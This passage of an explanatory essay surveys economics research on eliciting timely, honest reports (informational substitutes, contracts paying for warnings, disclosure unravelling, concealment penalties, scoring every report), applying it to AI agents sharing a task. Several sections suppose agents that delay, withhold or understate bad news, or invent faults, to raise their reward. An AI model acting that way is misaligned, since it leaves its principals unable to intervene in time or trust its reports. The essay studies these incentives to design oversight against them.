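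Sharing information late doesn't make the final forecast less accurate, because that forecast still includes everyone's information. A principal who checked only the final forecast would find nothing wrong, even though the earlier ones were of little use.

Gao and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment that confirmed the predicted behaviour when participants knew the order of turns. Evidence from other kinds of prediction market is mixed. Chen and colleagues report that some attempts to manipulate prices succeeded, while some markets proved robust.

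### Informational substitutes and complements

Chen and Waggoner (2017), in *Informational Substitutes*, explain these results with an idea from the economics of goods. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, and complements if each is worth more. A barometer reading and a look at the clouds are probably substitutes for someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Temperature and dew point are complements, because each is only weak evidence about rain on its own, but rain is much more likely when the two are close together.

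For the formal definition, let V(A) be the expected score of the best forecast that someone can make after seeing signal A. Let A′ be any partial or noisy version of A. Signals A and B are substitutes if, for every such A′,

V(A′ and B) − V(A′) ≥ V(A and B) − V(A).

This means that B adds less to a forecast when the forecaster already knows more about A. The signals are complements if the inequality is reversed for every A′. With more than two signals, the same condition must hold for groups of them.

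In the three-turn game, Bob's expected payment is the left-hand side of the definition if Alice's first report reveals A′, and the right-hand side if she reveals everything. Alice wants Bob to earn as little as possible, so she should reveal everything when the signals are substitutes and nothing when they are complements.

Chen and Waggoner prove that, for any number of participants, everyone reveals their information promptly in every equilibrium if the signals are substitutes, and everyone delays if they are complements. Both results assume that the inequalities are strict and that people can infer each other's signals from honest reports. Conversely, whenever signals are not substitutes, some order of turns has no equilibrium in which everyone reveals their information promptly.

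The definition must include partial versions of a signal because Alice can choose to reveal only part of what she knows. Suppose the outcome has two components. Alice and Bob both know the first, and each holds one of two fair bits whose XOR gives the second. Under the logarithmic rule, Bob earns 1 if Alice reveals everything or nothing, but 0 if she reveals only the first component. Alice therefore does best by first truthfully reporting that component, which Bob could have reported himself, and withholding her bit, which he needs to determine the second.

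### The scoring rule matters too

The same signals can be substitutes under one scoring rule and not under another. In an example from Chen and Waggoner, an event has a 90% chance of happening, and Alice and Bob have conditionally independent readings that are each right 80% of the time. One negative reading leaves the event more likely than not, but two reduce its probability to 36%. Under the Brier reward, Alice therefore does better by speaking second.

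| Information | Scoring rule | Alice earns if honest at once | Alice earns if silent until her last turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 80% readings, event 50% likely | Logarithmic | 0.278 | 0.182 |
| Two 80% readings, event 90% likely | Logarithmic | 0.105 | 0.085 |
| Two 80% readings, event 90% likely | Brier | 0.0152 | 0.0190 |
| XOR of two bits, each 60% likely to be 1 | Logarithmic | 0.028 | 0.971 |

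Changing the scoring rule can't always solve the problem. Chen and Waggoner prove that if an event is the XOR of two independent bits, each with a 25% to 75% chance of being 1, the bits are complements under every proper scoring rule. They also show that no signals are substitutes under every rule, except in trivial cases where one signal provides as much information as all of them together.

Ban classifies a common kind of forecast, in which Alice and Bob estimate a number and their errors are normally distributed. Under the logarithmic rule, whether Alice is promptly honest depends on the correlation between their errors and on whose errors are larger. The table gives the range of correlations for which she is honest when forecasting starts without an informative public forecast.

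| Typical size of Bob's error | Correlations at which Alice is promptly honest |
|---|---|
| Half of Alice's | −0.59 to 0.84 |
| Equal to Alice's | −0.5 to just below 1 |
| Twice Alice's | −0.37 to 0.5 |

Ban summarises the result by saying that prompt honesty requires a low correlation, but even a high positive correlation does no harm when the errors are equally large. A strongly negative correlation is a problem because the errors tend to cancel, which makes the two estimates much more useful together. A high positive correlation is also a problem when Bob's errors are much larger than Alice's. His estimate is then useful mainly for working out how far off hers is, so the two are again more useful together.

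An informative opening forecast narrows the range of correlations that keep Alice honest. If the forecast is as precise as each of two equally precise signals, the lowest such correlation rises from −0.5 to about −0.27.

Under the quadratic rule, which extends the Brier score to numerical forecasts, Alice never does best by reporting honestly right away in this setting. For some positive correlations, small distortions reduce her earnings, but a large enough one increases them. Ban suggests countering such incentives by paying less for later reports, as do Chen and colleagues.

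### Agents that share a task

Similar incentives can arise when people build on a shared result and each is paid for what they add. Chen and Waggoner apply their theory to contests in which participants take turns improving a machine-learning model and are paid for how much they reduce its error on test data. They also discuss Jain and colleagues' model of question-and-answer forums, in which each user can post only once. In one version, a user's chance of winning is proportional to how much her answer adds to the earlier ones. Users therefore post immediately if their answers are substitutes and wait if they are complements.

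Suppose two agents are preparing a software release, and each earns credit for improving a shared estimate of its chance of success. If both see the same test fail, each gains by reporting it first. But suppose instead that one learns that a service loses data whenever it restarts, and the other learns that the release will restart it. Neither fact is alarming by itself, so most of the credit goes to the agent that reports second. Both agents then have a reason to wait, but the principal needs both facts as soon as possible.

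This rivalry arises only when each agent is paid separately for what it adds. If the agents share one reward for the outcome, neither gains by withholding information from the other. Ban shows that giving every forecaster the score of the final forecast makes honest reporting optimal but gives them no reason to report early.

Under other payment rules, an agent may hold back even if it has only one turn. The bluffing paper by Chen and colleagues also studies a dynamic parimutuel market, in which people buy shares in an outcome at changing prices and the holders of winning shares divide all the money. When a better-informed trader buys more of the winning shares, each share pays less. If Alice expects a perfectly informed trader to follow her, and believes an outcome has probability p, she moves the forecast from 0.5 only as far as p². With a belief of 0.8 she stops at 0.64, and with a belief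 below about 0.71 she doesn't trade at all. An agent whose work will go to an expert reviewer could have a similar reason to understate what it knows if the reviewer's contribution reduces the agent's reward.

The models also assume that everyone knows how the signals are related and when each participant will speak. Agents working on an unfamiliar task often couldn't tell whether their findings were substitutes or complements. An agent that is unsure what a colleague knows may still do best to share its information. In another coin example from the bluffing paper, Alice sees one of the two coins, while Bob has a 50% chance of seeing the same coin and otherwise sees nothing. Alice does best to reveal everything immediately.

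Exchanging honest probabilities may not be enough for agents to share what they know. Two agents who each hold a fair bit could exchange honest forecasts of 0.5 indefinitely without discovering that their bits together determine the answer. They would have to exchange the bits. Ban is sceptical of asking experts for their private evidence instead of a forecast, because they often don't know which part of their belief comes from information that only they have. This may be less of an obstacle for a software agent that can pass on its test results.

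Delay can do more damage in a shared task than in a prediction market. The market models assume that reports don't affect the outcome and that everyone gets their last turn, so all the information eventually comes out. In a shared task, the principal may need a warning early enough to intervene, and the task may fail or end before an agent waiting for its last turn has reported.

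## Paying an agent for early warning of failure

A principal who stops a project after a warning has to compensate the agent for its loss, as in the ten-step task. It is hard to do this without making failure as attractive as success. This is a problem in contract theory, which studies how payments for results can motivate work that the principal cannot observe. *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) lists online labour markets and groups of AI agents among the field's applications.

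### Hidden effort and a private signal

Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model a project that runs as follows.

1. The principal announces what she will pay in each case.
2. The agent chooses high or low effort, which the principal cannot see. High effort costs the agent an extra amount k.
3. The agent privately sees a signal x, which is the probability that the project will succeed. High effort makes high values of x more likely.
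4. The agent reports a value of x, and the principal may cancel the project.
5. If the project continues, everyone sees whether it succeeds. If she cancels it, nobody learns how it would have turned out.

The contract sets success pay, failure pay and warning pay. The agent receives warning pay if its report leads to cancellation. Both sides are risk-neutral, and the agent's pay cannot fall below a fixed minimum.

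Suppose that under high effort every value of x from 0 to 1 is equally likely, so the average chance of success is 1/2. Under low effort x has density 2(1 − x), which makes low values more common and gives an average of 1/3. Success is worth 6 to the principal, failure costs her 4, and the minimum pay is 0.

### When the signal is free

If the principal cannot cancel, the cheapest contract that motivates high effort pays nothing for failure and a fixed amount for success, whatever the agent reported. High effort raises the chance of success by 1/6, so the payment for success must be 6k to cover the agent's effort cost of k. The agent receives it half the time, so the expected payment is 3k. The principal would pay the same if the agent had no signal, so the signal costs her nothing extra.

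The principal can still profit from an early warning, as long as her response doesn't interfere with the project. Levitt and Snyder's example is an investment that pays off only if the project fails, such as a licence for a rival technology. Suppose the licence costs 1 and is worth 2 after a failure. A principal who always buys it breaks even on average, but one who buys it only when the agent reports a chance of success below 0.5 gains 0.25 per project.

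However, the agent is as indifferent to reporting as it would be if only the final report were scored. The model assumes that an indifferent agent tells the truth, but in practice the principal would probably have to add a small reward for accuracy.

### When a warning ends the project

Now suppose the principal cancels every project with a reported x below 0.4, her break-even point (0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 4 = 0). An agent that lets the project continue expects x times the success pay. Warning pay must therefore be exactly 0.4 times success pay. If it were lower, an agent with a signal just below 0.4 would overstate the project's chances. If it were higher, an agent with a signal just above 0.4 would raise a false alarm.

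The agent's expected pay is now success pay multiplied by the average of x or 0.4, whichever is larger. For a cutoff z, that average is

(1 + z²)/2 under high effort, and

1/3 + z² − z³/3 under low effort.

At z = 0.4 the averages are 0.58 with high effort and 0.472 with low effort. High effort now raises the agent's expected pay by only 0.108 times success pay, compared with 1/6 before. Success pay must therefore rise from 6k to k/0.108, or about 9.3k. Warning pay is about 3.7k, and the agent's expected pay rises from 3k to about 5.4k.

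Motivating effort costs the principal more when it cancels projects, because it never sees how they would have turned out. Under low effort, 64% of signals fall below 0.4, compared with 40% under high effort. Most projects with signals that low would fail if they ran to the end, and the agent would earn nothing. If the principal cancels them, the agent gets the same warning pay whether its signal was 0.39 or 0.01. Levitt and Snyder expect gentler interventions to have a weaker version of this effect. Extra staff, or even a well-timed phone call, can change the result, which makes it poorer evidence of how hard the agent worked.

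In general, warning pay lies between success pay and the pay for a failure the agent didn't warn about. In the ten-step task, warning pay must be at least 0.25, the amount an agent with a fault can expect if it keeps quiet. It must also be below 0.9, the amount an agent without a fault can expect, or that agent would report a fault that doesn't exist.

The ability to cancel can even lead the principal to give up on high effort. If k is 0.3, a principal who cannot cancel earns 0.1 by paying for high effort and would lose money on low effort. A principal who can cancel earns the most, 0.72, by paying the minimum in every case. The agent then makes little effort but has no reason to hide its signal. Levitt and Snyder suggest that this partly explains why firms often tie pay only loosely to results.

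### Letting some losing projects run

The principal can reduce the cost of warnings by cancelling fewer projects. The table shows what she earns in the example at different cutoffs if k is 0.1.

| Cancels below | Success pay | Warning pay | Project's expected return | Agent's expected pay | Principal's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.60 | None | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 1.60 | 0.35 | 1.25 |
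| 0.31 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.76 | 0.43 | 1.33 |
| 0.4 | 0.93 | 0.37 | 1.80 | 0.54 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The best cutoff is about 0.31, although every project below 0.4 loses money on average. Projects just below break-even lose little, and letting them finish shows the principal more about the agent's effort. Lowering the cutoff from 0.4 to 0.31 costs her 0.04 in returns but saves her 0.11 in pay. Levitt and Snyder prove that she should always let some losing projects run if she wants high effort, and that she should always cancel some. Continuing a few of the flagged projects at random would be better still.

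The principal must commit not to cancel when the agent reports a signal of 0.35. By then the agent's effort is over, and she would rather cancel than accept an expected loss of 0.5. If the agent expects her to cancel, it will overstate its chances of success, because continuing is worth 0.27 to it and warning pay is only 0.24.

One solution is to let the agent decide whether to cancel the project. With success pay of 0.78 and warning pay of 0.24, it will cancel exactly when its signal is below 0.31. This works even if the signal is only a vague impression that no contract could refer to. Levitt and Snyder also mention moving a team off site with its own budget and authority, or having a principal who is too busy to interfere. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, reach a similar conclusion about company boards, which both advise and monitor a chief executive. An executive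 who shares information gets better advice but closer monitoring, so shareholders can be better off with a board that is friendly to management.

A principal who cannot commit can get honest warnings only if she cancels at the break-even point. If a cutoff keeps the agent honest, an agent exactly at that cutoff expects the same pay whether the project continues or stops. The principal therefore expects to pay the same either way, so she considers only whether the project is expected to make money. In the example, this reduces her profit from 1.33 to 1.26.

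The principal sometimes earns more by not asking for warnings. Suppose success is worth 9, failure costs 1, and k is 0.5, so the break-even signal is 0.1. She earns 2.50 if she pays for high effort and never cancels, 2.49 if she also pays for warnings, and 2.43 if she accepts low effort. If she could commit to cancelling only when the signal is below about 0.05, she would earn 2.52 with warnings. These differences are small, but they show that early information can be worth less than the incentives it weakens.

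Instead of limiting its intervention, a board should sometimes commit to intervening more than it will later want to. In a model described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Information, Incentives, and CEO Replacement* (2019), a chief executive privately knows whether a project will be an easy success. To get that information, the board would have to overpay executives with easy projects. It can reduce the overpayment by promising to replace the executive after poor performance, even when no better candidate exists.

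### Getting an agent to look for bad news

In Levitt and Snyder's model, the agent receives the signal without having to look for it. But an agent often has to look for problems, and can avoid bad news by not looking. *When and How to Reward Bad News* (Kuvalekar and Ravi, 2018) studies an agent that is paid a wage while it investigates a project. The agent divides its time between looking for proof that the project will work and looking for proof that it won't. The principal commits to a reward for each kind of proof, but she can fire the agent at any time.

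If the reward for reporting bad news is worth less than a continuing wage, the agent puts off looking for bad news and searches for good news instead. The principal grows more pessimistic as no good news arrives. When she is about to give up, the agent starts spending just enough time looking for flaws to keep her from firing it, because finding none reassures her. In the paper's numerical illustration, where searching uncovers flaws 20 times as fast as it uncovers proof of success, this takes only about 5% of the agent's time.

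A reward that is too small therefore changes nothing. Kuvalekar and Ravi prove that the principal should either pay nothing for bad news or pay as much as for good news. An intermediate payment is not optimal here because this agent cannot shirk, so the principal only has to influence what it works on.

Paying for bad news is best if flaws are easy enough to find and the investigation is expensive, while paying nothing is best if proof of success is easy enough to find. In some intermediate cases, the principal should reward bad news only if she starts out optimistic about the project, because she then expects to pay the reward less often.

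Warnings may also be missing because employees' pay gave them no reason to look for bugs, rather than because they hid the bugs they found. Kuvalekar and Ravi say the spread of bug bounties, which are payments for finding software flaws, is consistent with this explanation.

How much the principal must pay to hear bad news also depends on whether the agent has to keep working. Levitt and Snyder's agent has finished its work before it sees the signal, so it loses nothing by letting a doomed project continue. In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (2026), an agent must keep working until it succeeds and may privately discover that further work is futile. If the agent grows more optimistic when it finds no such evidence, the principal pays no more than she would if she could see the discovery herself. The bonus she offers only just covers the effort of an agent that has found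 nothing wrong, so an agent that knows the project is doomed would rather stop.

### Paying for failure itself

In *Motivating Innovation*, Manso (2011) shows that a principal may want to reward even a failure that everyone can see. In his model, the agent works for two periods and can shirk, use a conventional method or try a new one. The principal sees only whether each period ends in success.

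Suppose the conventional method works 70% of the time, and a new one has an estimated 60% chance of working, which rises to 90% if the first attempt succeeds. An agent that tries the new method is 1.33 times as likely to fail in the first period as one that uses the conventional method (40% against 30%), but only 1.10 times as likely to succeed twice in a row (54% against 49%). An early failure is therefore better evidence than two successes that the agent tried the new method. If the agent is tempted enough to stay with the conventional method, the cheapest contract for getting it to try the new one pays it for failing early.

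An agent could also collect that payment by doing nothing. Manso's contract therefore raises the reward for two successes in a row, which a shirker is unlikely to achieve, and pays nothing for an early success alone. The principal must also be able to commit to the whole contract at the start, because a series of one-period contracts either costs more to motivate exploration or fails to motivate it. She may have to keep an agent she would rather dismiss, just as the principal in Levitt and Snyder's model may have to continue a project she would rather stop.

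Ederer and Manso tested the idea in a laboratory game about running a lemonade stand. One group earned a share of the profits from the second half only, so early failures didn't reduce their pay. This group ended the game at the best location 80% of the time, compared with 60% for people on a fixed wage and 40% for those who earned a share of all profits, according to InformationWeek's *Pay-For-Performance Compensation Limits Innovation*. The game measured willingness to explore, and the players had no private bad news to report.

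### Severance pay and company disclosures

Severance agreements give some evidence about reporting, because they promise executives money if they lose their jobs over bad news. Baginski, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Do Career Concerns Affect the Delay of Bad News Disclosure?*, found that managers with more reason to worry about their careers delayed bad news longer, but that managers promised a large enough payment on dismissal did not delay it. The study covered companies in the S&P 1500, and "large enough" meant about three to four times annual pay, according to Terry College of Business' *The softer side of severance pay*.

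In theory, the payment must also match what the agent loses by giving the warning. *Does Ex Ante Severance Pay Affect the Timeliness of Bad News Disclosure?* supports this, finding that severance pay does not speed up disclosure among the quarter of managers who would lose most, financially or otherwise, by leaving. However, companies choose whom to offer severance, so neither study shows that the payments caused the difference.

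*CEO Replacement Under Private Information* (Inderst and Mueller, 2010) shows that tying pay steeply to results may be a cheaper way than severance to get a poor executive to leave, because it makes staying unattractive to an executive who expects bad results.

Some companies have tried to reward employees directly for admitting that a project is failing. *Merck's New Cultural Cure* (McGraw-Hill, 2007) reports that the drug company Merck was promising stock options to scientists who abandoned losing projects, to free them for more promising drugs. The article gives no results.

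### Whether warning pay rewards poor work

Paying for bad news can reward the people who produce it. In Levitt and Snyder's model, this happens when the principal adds warning pay and leaves the rest of the contract unchanged. Suppose the principal in the example keeps success pay at 6k and adds warning pay of 2.4k. High effort then raises the agent's expected pay by only 0.65k, less than its cost of k, so the agent stops trying. If she also raises success pay to 9.3k, effort is worth its cost again. Confession training, which rewards AI models for admitting problems, raises the same concern.

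The damage also depends on what causes the bad news. If every signal below 0.4 were equally likely under high and low effort, cancelling projects with those signals would not weaken the incentive to work. Warning pay therefore costs more when problems come mostly from carelessness than when they come mostly from bad luck.

An agent might also invent a fault or cause one. Kuvalekar and Ravi leave this possibility out of their model. In Levitt and Snyder's model, an agent with a healthy project has no reason to do either, because continuing is worth more to it than warning pay. This stops being true if the principal sets warning pay too high. Even the correct amount can attract agents that are certain to fail. Such an agent would earn nothing from a contract that paid only for success, but in the example it could take the job, warn the principal and collect 3.7k.

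Sending help instead of cancelling can make the agent willing to report a fault, as in the ten-step task, but the problem remains because an agent that expects help has less reason to prevent faults.

According to Terry College of Business, Campbell's earlier research found that executives with severance agreements took more risks and that those risks tended to raise the firm's value. This is mildly reassuring because it is hard to reconcile with the idea that severance mainly rewards poor work, although better-run firms may have been more likely to offer severance.

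A principal who can check progress herself may not need to pay for warnings. Levitt and Snyder expect principals to monitor agents where monitoring is easy, as with a bank teller, and to pay for warnings where it is difficult, as in research. *The Power of Information for Intermediate States in Contract Design* (2026) studies contracts in which the principal observes the state of a project halfway through, then either makes a payment or ends the project. In *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026), a user makes a rough evaluation of an AI system's work, then decides whether a more expensive evaluation is worthwhile. These contracts don't rely on the agent's own account of its work, so they give it no reason to misreport.

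## What silence reveals, and deadlines for disclosure

A principal who does not reward warnings can still infer something from not receiving one. How much she can infer depends on whether she knows the agent has something to report. Economists have studied this mainly for verifiable reports, which the agent can back up with proof such as a test log. With such reports, the agent can stay silent but cannot lie.

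### When silence hides nothing

Suppose a task has a 0.9, 0.5 or 0.1 chance of success, each equally likely. The agent knows which, and the principal knows that it knows. The agent wants the principal's estimate of that chance to be as high as possible, perhaps because she stops tasks that look hopeless.

If the agent never reported anything, the principal would estimate 0.5, the average. An agent with a 0.9 chance would do better to prove it. Once the principal expects this, she infers that a silent agent has a chance of 0.5 or 0.1 and estimates 0.3, the average of the two, so an agent with a 0.5 chance proves it too. Only an agent with a 0.1 chance then gains nothing by speaking, and it gains nothing by staying silent either, because the principal can infer its chance.

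Economists call this unravelling. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2010) traces the argument to several authors, including Milgrom in 1981 and Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. Unravelling requires no payment for honesty, but proof must cost little and the principal must be sure the agent knows the answer.

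### When the agent may not know

Midway through a task, the principal usually can't tell whether the agent has found anything. Dye showed in 1985 that this is enough to stop the unravelling. Suppose there is only a 50% chance that the agent in the example knows its chance of success, and an agent that doesn't know has no way to prove its ignorance. Agents with chances of 0.9 and 0.5 still speak. A silent agent is now either uninformed (probability 1/2, with an average chance of 0.5) or hiding a chance of 0.1 (probability 1/6). The principal's estimate is

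(1/2 × 0.5 + 1/6 × 0.1) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 0.40.

An agent with a 0.1 chance therefore gains 0.30 by staying silent. The principal could not solve the problem by being more suspicious. Acharya and colleagues prove that her estimate of a silent agent is already the lowest that any pattern of disclosure could justify. In the example, her estimate would be 0.42 if only agents with a 0.9 chance spoke, and 0.50 if all informed agents spoke or none did.

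The agent becomes more likely to know as the task goes on, so silence becomes more suspicious. Suppose that every chance of success from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start, and let n be the probability that the agent still doesn't know. An informed agent speaks if its chance is above the principal's estimate of a silent agent, x. That estimate averages over uninformed agents and those with a chance below x:

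x = [n/2 + (1 − n)x²/2] / [n + (1 − n)x],

which gives x = √n / (1 + √n).

| Probability that the agent knows | Agent speaks if its chance of success is above |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 |
| 75% | 0.33 |
| 90% | 0.24 |
| 99% | 0.09 |

An agent that learns early on that its chance is 0.3 stays silent until the principal is about 82% sure that the agent knows. The agent delays longer when the news is worse. A principal could probably shorten the delay without paying for warnings by removing the agent's excuse that it didn't know, for instance by scheduling a test and checking that the agent ran it.

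Unravelling can also fail because people are too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested the theory in a laboratory game where one player had private information and could choose whether to disclose it to another. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. The amount senders withheld was closely related to how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average, so silence seems to have been a reasonable response to lenient receivers. A principal who never finds out what silent agents knew lacks the feedback that could teach her to be more suspicious of silence.

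### Waiting for other news

So far, the agent has had no reason to expect the principal's opinion of silent agents to improve. Acharya and colleagues add a public announcement that is related to what the agent knows, such as a competitor's results.

Suppose the principal estimates a silent agent's chance at 0.40, and the agent could prove that its chance is 0.45. The announcement is equally likely to raise the estimate for a silent agent to 0.60 or lower it to 0.25. By waiting, the agent loses 0.05 for each day before the announcement. If the estimate rises, the agent stays silent and gains 0.15 for each day afterwards. If the estimate falls, the agent proves its 0.45 and loses nothing more. With ten days left after the announcement, the expected gain from waiting is 0.5 × 0.15 × 10 = 0.75. The agent therefore speaks now only if the announcement is more than 15 days away.

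Acharya and colleagues show that firms will disclose very little just before an announcement whose date everyone knows. Bad public news then triggers immediate disclosures from firms that were waiting, while good public news slows disclosure. They cite Tse and Tucker, who found that firms in the same industry issue earnings warnings close together, and sooner when market conditions are poor, but found no such clustering for good news.

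The effect arises only if firms had a chance to disclose before the news. If the news comes first, good news raises both what firms can prove and what investors expect of silent firms, and bad news lowers both. In the model, these changes cancel out, so firms disclose equally often after good and bad news.

A principal who announces a review date may likewise get fewer reports just before it. Based on the model, the principal could avoid this in two ways. One is to make the review equally likely to come at any time. Agents would still have some reason to wait, but there would be no known date before which reports drop off. The other is to make sure the review reveals everything an agent knows, so that the agent gains nothing by waiting.

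The agent may also expect to learn more itself. In *Not Only What but Also When*, Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014) model a manager who may learn up to two facts about a firm over two periods. He can prove each fact as soon as he learns it or wait, and investors see when he discloses a fact but not when he learned it. If he has disclosed only one fact by the end, the share price is at least as high if he disclosed it late as if he had disclosed it early. One might expect the opposite, since a manager who speaks early seems less likely to be hiding something.

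The explanation is what investors infer about the fact the manager has not disclosed. Suppose a drug company's manager reveals only that its drug works, and investors wonder whether he also knows how safe it is. If he revealed this in the second period, he may have known only the safety result in the first. In that case, he would have disclosed a mediocre safety result because he had nothing better, so investors can rule out that he had one. Mediocre results are worse than the average that investors would otherwise assume, so ruling them out raises the share price.

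Guttman and colleagues also find that managers who care more about the first period's share price disclose more often in that period. Their result on late disclosure is the opposite of the pattern in the reputation models of Smirnov and Starkov and of Gratton and colleagues, where early reports earn more trust. A principal therefore needs to know why agents wait before treating an early report as a sign of candour.

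### Penalties for hiding bad news

A principal can punish agents found to have hidden bad news, instead of relying on suspicion. GlaxoSmithKline agreed in 2012 to pay $3 billion for withholding information about the heart risks of its diabetes drug Avandia. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) uses this case to introduce a model of how such penalties affect disclosure.

In the simplest version, a firm's main asset is sound at first but may fail permanently. Only the manager sees the failure. His pay is proportional to p, the probability that investors assign to the asset being sound. After a failure, public evidence of it may appear at any time, and the manager then pays a fine if he hid it. He can avoid the fine by admitting the failure, and the only penalty for admitting it is that p falls to zero. He could also prove that a sound asset is sound, but suppose this is too expensive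 to be worthwhile.

In equilibrium, a manager with bad news admits the failure only with some probability on any given date, even if the fine for hiding it is large. If investors expected every such manager to admit it on a particular date, they would conclude that a manager who stayed silent then had a sound asset. p would jump to 1, and a manager with bad news would rather hide it and receive the higher pay.

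Suppose assets fail at an average rate of 0.5 a year, evidence of a failure appears at an average rate of once a year, and the fine is 0.6 of a year's pay at p = 1. Hiding a failure then costs the manager 0.6 a year on average and earns him p, so he says nothing while p is above 0.6. After 2.2 years of silence, p has fallen to 0.6, and managers with hidden failures start admitting them at a rate that keeps it there. The table shows the effect of larger fines.

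| Fine, in years of full pay | Value of p after a long silence | Years for p to fall to that value | Average time a failure then stays hidden, in years | Share of those failures that managers admit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 1 or more | 1 | – | 0 | 100% |

A larger fine for hiding a failure makes silence stronger evidence that a firm is sound. Managers of sound firms then have less need to pay for proof, and Marinovic and Varas show that heavy penalties can leave them better off than no penalties. The model assumes that admitting a failure removes the risk of being sued, but there is no consensus that it does in practice.

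The manager hides a failure for longer if the asset might recover, because he may never have to admit it. Marinovic and Varas cite a survey in which some chief financial officers gave this reason for delaying bad news. An agent that thinks it can still repair a fault has the same reason to wait.

A principal might also penalize agents that admit a problem late. In an extension of the model, such a penalty makes admission less attractive relative to the chance of never being caught. If the penalty grows every day, it also gives the manager a reason to admit the failure today instead of tomorrow. Once he is late, a fixed penalty only discourages him from admitting it.

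Penalties also depend on someone looking for hidden failures. In another extension, a whistle-blower receives a reward for proving concealment but has to pay for the investigation. If investigating costs a tenth of the reward, it is worthwhile only when at least 10% of silent firms are hiding something. Some concealment must therefore remain, or nobody would investigate. Raising the fine without changing the reward does not reduce that 10%, because whistle-blowers respond by investigating less. A principal who can commit to regular checks avoids this problem.

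### A deadline for reporting good news

Agents sometimes hide good news too, because the principal would use it in a way that harms them. *Screening for breakthroughs* (Curello and Sinander, 2025) gives the example of a manager who notices that a worker on her team has acquired a skill that would be more useful elsewhere in the company. The manager wants to keep the worker, but headquarters decides where the worker goes and learns about the skill only if she reports it.

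Suppose the worker produces 1 a year on the team. Elsewhere, the worker produces 2 a year with the skill and nothing without it. The best scheme for headquarters is to set a deadline. A manager who has reported nothing keeps the worker full-time until the deadline, then loses the worker whether or not the worker has the skill. If she reports the skill before the deadline, she permanently keeps a share of the worker's time that is worth exactly as much to her as having the worker full-time until the deadline.

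In this example, the best deadline is the date by which the skill is 50% likely to have appeared, because the worker is half as productive on the team as in the new role. If the skill takes two years to appear on average, with the same chance of appearing at any moment, the deadline comes after about 1.4 years. If both sides discount the future at 10% a year, a manager who reports the skill at the start keeps 13% of the worker's time.

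| What headquarters does | Average yearly output, discounted |
|---|---|
| Lets the manager keep the worker forever | 1.00 |
| Moves the worker immediately | 1.67 |
| Sets the best deadline | 1.73 |
| Moves the worker when the skill appears, if it could see this | 1.83 |

The manager would do equally well by reporting now, later or never. In this example, this is because headquarters would like her to keep none of the worker's time and so gives her no more than it must.

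That explanation doesn't always work, because the principal may not want to give the agent as little as possible. Curello and Sinander's main application is unemployment insurance, where the agent is a worker who has privately received a job offer. The state cares about the worker's welfare, so cutting the reward for reporting could make both of them worse off.

Their general argument is that the best scheme leaves the agent indifferent between reporting today and waiting. If the agent strictly prefers to report today, today's reward must be better than a mixture of the terms it would get while waiting and the reward for reporting tomorrow. Then either today's reward is more generous than the terms the principal would most like to give an agent that has reported, or the waiting terms or tomorrow's reward are less generous than those terms. The principal can therefore gain by cutting today's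 reward, improving the waiting terms or raising tomorrow's reward. A small enough change still leaves the agent willing to report, so the original scheme was not the best available.

The principal offers the good terms first because the reward for reporting has to match whatever the agent could still get by staying silent. Only good terms still to come increase the reward she must offer for a report. Before a breakthrough, she also prefers the agent to have good terms, so she loses nothing by offering them early.

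When intermediate terms are more efficient than alternating between good and bad ones, the principal should worsen the terms gradually. Curello and Sinander note that Germany and France cut unemployment benefits at a deadline, while Italy reduces them gradually. They also recommend later deadlines for people who are likely to take longer to find work.

The principal, here headquarters, has to commit to the deadline. If the skill hasn't appeared by then, headquarters would rather leave the worker on the team, and a manager who expects it to do so has no reason to report.

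This scheme is less suitable for bad news. An agent can't easily fake a breakthrough, because the principal can try it out before paying much for it. But if the agent reports a fault and the principal cancels the task, she may never learn whether the warning was justified. A deadline also worsens the terms for every silent agent, so applying one to bad news would punish agents whose tasks were going well and encourage them to invent faults. A principal who wants to hear about faults should instead penalize only agents that knew about a fault and hid it. To do that fairly, she needs evidence of what the agent knew and when.

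## Scoring rules that reward early reports

A principal who pays for every report, not just the last, doesn't have to prove what an agent knew and when. An agent that keeps quiet about a fault loses money with each outdated report. Such payments work only if the principal weights the reports properly and eventually sees the outcome.

### Scoring every report

Suppose the agent makes reports r1, r2, ..., rT and receives

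w1·S(r1, Y) + w2·S(r2, Y) + ... + wT·S(rT, Y),

where S is a strictly proper scoring rule and the weights are positive and fixed in advance. Each report appears in only one term. If it doesn't affect the outcome or what the agent can learn and report later, the agent earns the most by maximising each term separately, so it states its current belief every time. It loses nothing by changing its mind, unlike the forecaster in Deb and colleagues' example, who had to give the same answer three times to be hired.

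The principal can create the same incentives by scoring one report picked at random. If W is the sum of the weights, she picks report t with probability wt/W and pays W times its score. The agent's expected pay is unchanged as long as it can't predict which report she will pick. This reduces the work of scoring but makes the agent's pay more variable.

In the ten-step task, suppose the principal pays the Brier reward for the report at each step, weighted by 0.1. An agent that sees the fault at step 3 then believes the chance of success is 0.25. Each time it repeats the starting figure of 0.64, it loses 0.1 × (0.64 − 0.25)² = 0.015 on average. If it waits until the last report to tell the truth, it loses 0.106 in total, whereas it would lose nothing if only the final report were scored.

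These payments also reward an agent for checking for problems early. Knowing whether the fault has appeared reduces the average squared error by 0.101, so an agent that checks at step 3 instead of step 6 earns 0.03 more on average.

Under the Brier rule, however, small distortions still reduce an agent's expected score only slightly. If an agent with belief p gains b for each unit it adds to a report with weight w, its best report is p + b/(2w). With b = 0.02 and w = 0.1, an agent that believes 0.25 reports 0.35. Raising the weight to 1 reduces the report to 0.26.

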